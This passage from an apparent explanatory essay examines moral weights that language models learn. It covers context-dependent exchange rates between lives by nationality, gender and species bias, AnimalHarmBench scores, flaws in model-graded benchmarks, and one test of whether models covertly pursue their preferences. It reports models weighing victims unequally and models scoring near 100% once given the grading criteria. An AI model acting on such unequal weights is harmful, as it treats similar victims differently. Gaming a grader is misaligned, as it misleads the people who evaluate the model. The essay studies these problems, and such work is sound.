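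The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but a high correlation is easy to get when the list includes both nuclear war and a gift of $100. The order changed a lot within narrower categories, and animals and human lives were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another, and 3.68 times as high for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

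Because of the logarithm, a shift in utility can have a larger effect on an exchange rate counted in lives. In the invented example, multiplying a utility gap of 0.5 by 2.47 would raise the rate from 2.7 people to about 12.

Some of the reversals are alarming. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when the task was a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. An auditor who tested only the bare question would have missed this.

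Other researchers doubt that a single set of utilities can describe a model's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should want about $10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly reports that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does, using data that include the Moral Machine's characters.

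"Ten Americans for one Japanese person" describes GPT-4o's answers to one kind of question, not a fixed property of the model. But if the weights depend on whether the user is writing an essay or a Reddit post, that is also a problem, because a system that relies on them will treat similar victims differently for no good reason.

### Tests on newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o also have consistent rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-back choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and topic. High accuracy shows that a model ranks the groups consistently, but not how far apart it places them.

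They then tested whether each model produced better work when the prize would fund an outcome it ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of language models compared the entries without information about the prizes. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do its best raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the panel could detect better work.

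This is reassuring for anyone who fears that models secretly pursue these preferences as goals, but less so for automated harm reduction, where the choice itself is the output. If a model ranks emergency reports unequally, the ranking can delay someone's ambulance even if the model has no underlying goal.

Language models can also treat people unequally when they aren't forced to choose between them. *When the Top Answer Decides* describes six models that rated how acceptable it would be to harm a man or a woman for a greater good, such as finding a kidnapped child. In all 120 combinations of model, act and stake, the average rating was more permissive when the victim was a man, though some gaps were tiny. Without a greater good at stake, the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture were small.

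### Harm to animals

Research on AI and animals has mostly looked for speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found it in word vectors, the numerical representations of words that language software learns from text. The paper compared how close the vectors for positive adjectives are to those for humans, farmed animals and other animals.

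*Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that chatbots value animals less than humans, and farmed animals least of all, and that they often fail to condemn speciesist statements. On a standard questionnaire, however, their answers showed weaker speciesist attitudes than people's did. In dilemmas between a human and an animal with equal mental capacities, their answers tended to favor neither. When the capacities differed, the answers often favored whichever individual had more.

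Simple prejudice against animals doesn't easily explain that pattern. A pig's mental capacities don't drop when a farmer buys it, so capacities alone don't explain why the model gives farmed animals less weight. The model probably learned both philosophers' arguments and other people's habits from its training text.

AnimalHarmBench, first presented in 2025, tests the advice models give. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, three language models graded each answer by whether it would probably increase the risk of harm to animals, decrease it or have no clear effect. The answers showed the same bias people have toward popular animals such as elephants and dolphins.

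The first version of AnimalHarmBench penalized answers that might help someone break the law, even to rescue an animal, but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* describes the replacement, in which a language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria. These include whether the answer acknowledges evidence that the animal can suffer, whether it puts severe harms before minor ones, and whether it avoids favoring animals for their looks or familiarity. The average of these grades is a score from 0 to 1.

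| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training | 0.723 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.720 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.704 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 |

The extra training used only about 3,000 synthetic examples and moved the smallest model from last place to first. Scores can range from 0 to 1, but Qwen3-32B scored about 0.56 when told to answer as an orthodox follower of Descartes, who thought animals were machines, and about 0.84 when told to oppose speciesism. Most of the range therefore goes unused, and the gap of 0.07 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is larger than it looks. The score also doesn't measure how many chickens a model would treat as equal to one dog, so it is not a moral weight.

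Later tests are more realistic. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes a benchmark that also measures whether a model offers useful alternatives instead of just refusing. *How can we increase consideration for animal welfare in AI* introduces MANTA, which tests whether a model's responses stop showing concern for animals under pressure over several turns of conversation.

### When one model grades another

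A question about a farmed pig and a wild boar illustrates the weakness of automated grading. When asked which animal it would save, Claude Haiku said the boar, because people can breed another farmed pig but an ecosystem can't easily replace a boar. The grader failed this answer for prejudice. It passed Gemini's answer that the choice depends on the user's ethical framework, even though Sentient Futures designed the new scoring not to reward evasion.

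A reader objected that Haiku's answer wasn't prejudiced, and that species can be a reasonable guide to morally relevant traits, as when someone chooses between an octopus and a shrimp. That example is fair, since the two animals may well differ in how much they can suffer. In the boar case, the grader followed its instructions, which list wildness as a superficial property. The dispute is about the instructions, so a high score partly measures agreement with the people who wrote them.

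The grader may also overlook the same things as the model it grades. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other, probably because the models learn from similar text. If both models give fish too little weight, the grader will pass answers that ignore fish. Adding two more language models to the panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A better check would be to have people grade a sample of the answers.

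Goodhart's law also applies to the benchmark. Its developers found that models given the grading criteria could score close to 100%, and a company that trained its models on those criteria would get roughly the same result.

### Learned and written weights

The main advantage of a learned weight is that it can take context into account. A formula based on mass can't distinguish a stroller from a shopping cart. Google's image classifier had no access to the nurse's request that explained a father's photographs, and a language model that could read it might have cleared him at once. A language model could also use a description of a pedestrian crouching to reach under a parked robotaxi, a situation that no severity scale has a level for.

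The main disadvantage of a learned weight is that nobody can look it up and object to it, as they could with the numbers in Google's patent. Designers would reject a written rule that valued one Japanese person at ten Americans, but a model can learn such a weight without their approval. Trhlik and colleagues needed 122,500 answers to estimate a single model's weights for just 50 outcomes in five contexts.

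The estimate may also not hold for the model's next version. The Llama result shows how little training it takes to change a model's behavior toward animals. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played six citizens per question. This raised the small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73% to 91%. The experiment shows that developers can change a model's moral weights, but it doesn't settle who should choose the new ones. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports that a gentler method, putting an instruction in the prompt, only partly reduced the bias in GPT-4.

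A sensible compromise is to have the language model read the case and estimate who might be harmed, how badly and with what probability, and then have ordinary software multiply those estimates by weights that people have written down. The model's severity estimates could still reflect a preference for some victims over others. Developers can test for that by changing only the victim's nationality in a few thousand cases and checking whether the estimates change. They would have to repeat the test in each context where they use the model, and after every update.

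### Whether a model should trade lives at all

Many people would say that a model shouldn't have an exchange rate between lives, and that it should decline to choose when asked "ten Americans or one Japanese person?" The method can't easily represent this view. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function can represent an absolute prohibition only through awkward devices such as infinite values. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that a forced choice records a clear judgment and a deeply conflicted one in the same way, although the second may deserve less authority.

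A common argument is that anyone who ranks harms is already trading them off against each other. Suppose a model sorts 200 emergency reports for a team that can answer 20 in the next hour. The people whose reports it puts first get help first. If it refuses to sort them, the team will probably work in order of arrival, which favors people who can reach a phone quickly.

The reply is convincing about sorting, but it doesn't justify unequal rates, because equal weights also produce a ranking. A model can rank a report of ten trapped people above a report of one without any information about where they come from. When two reports are equally urgent, it can return a tie and the software can draw lots, as New York's ventilator rules prescribe. A developer could therefore have the model refuse to compare nationalities and still use it to sort the queue.

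Animals are harder to weigh because equal weights are not an obvious default. Few people would value a dog as much as a child. If a developer doesn't specify weights, the model relies on whatever its training text implies about dogs, pigs and fish. A rough written weight would often be enough to settle the decision, as with braking for a dog, and people could at least argue about it.
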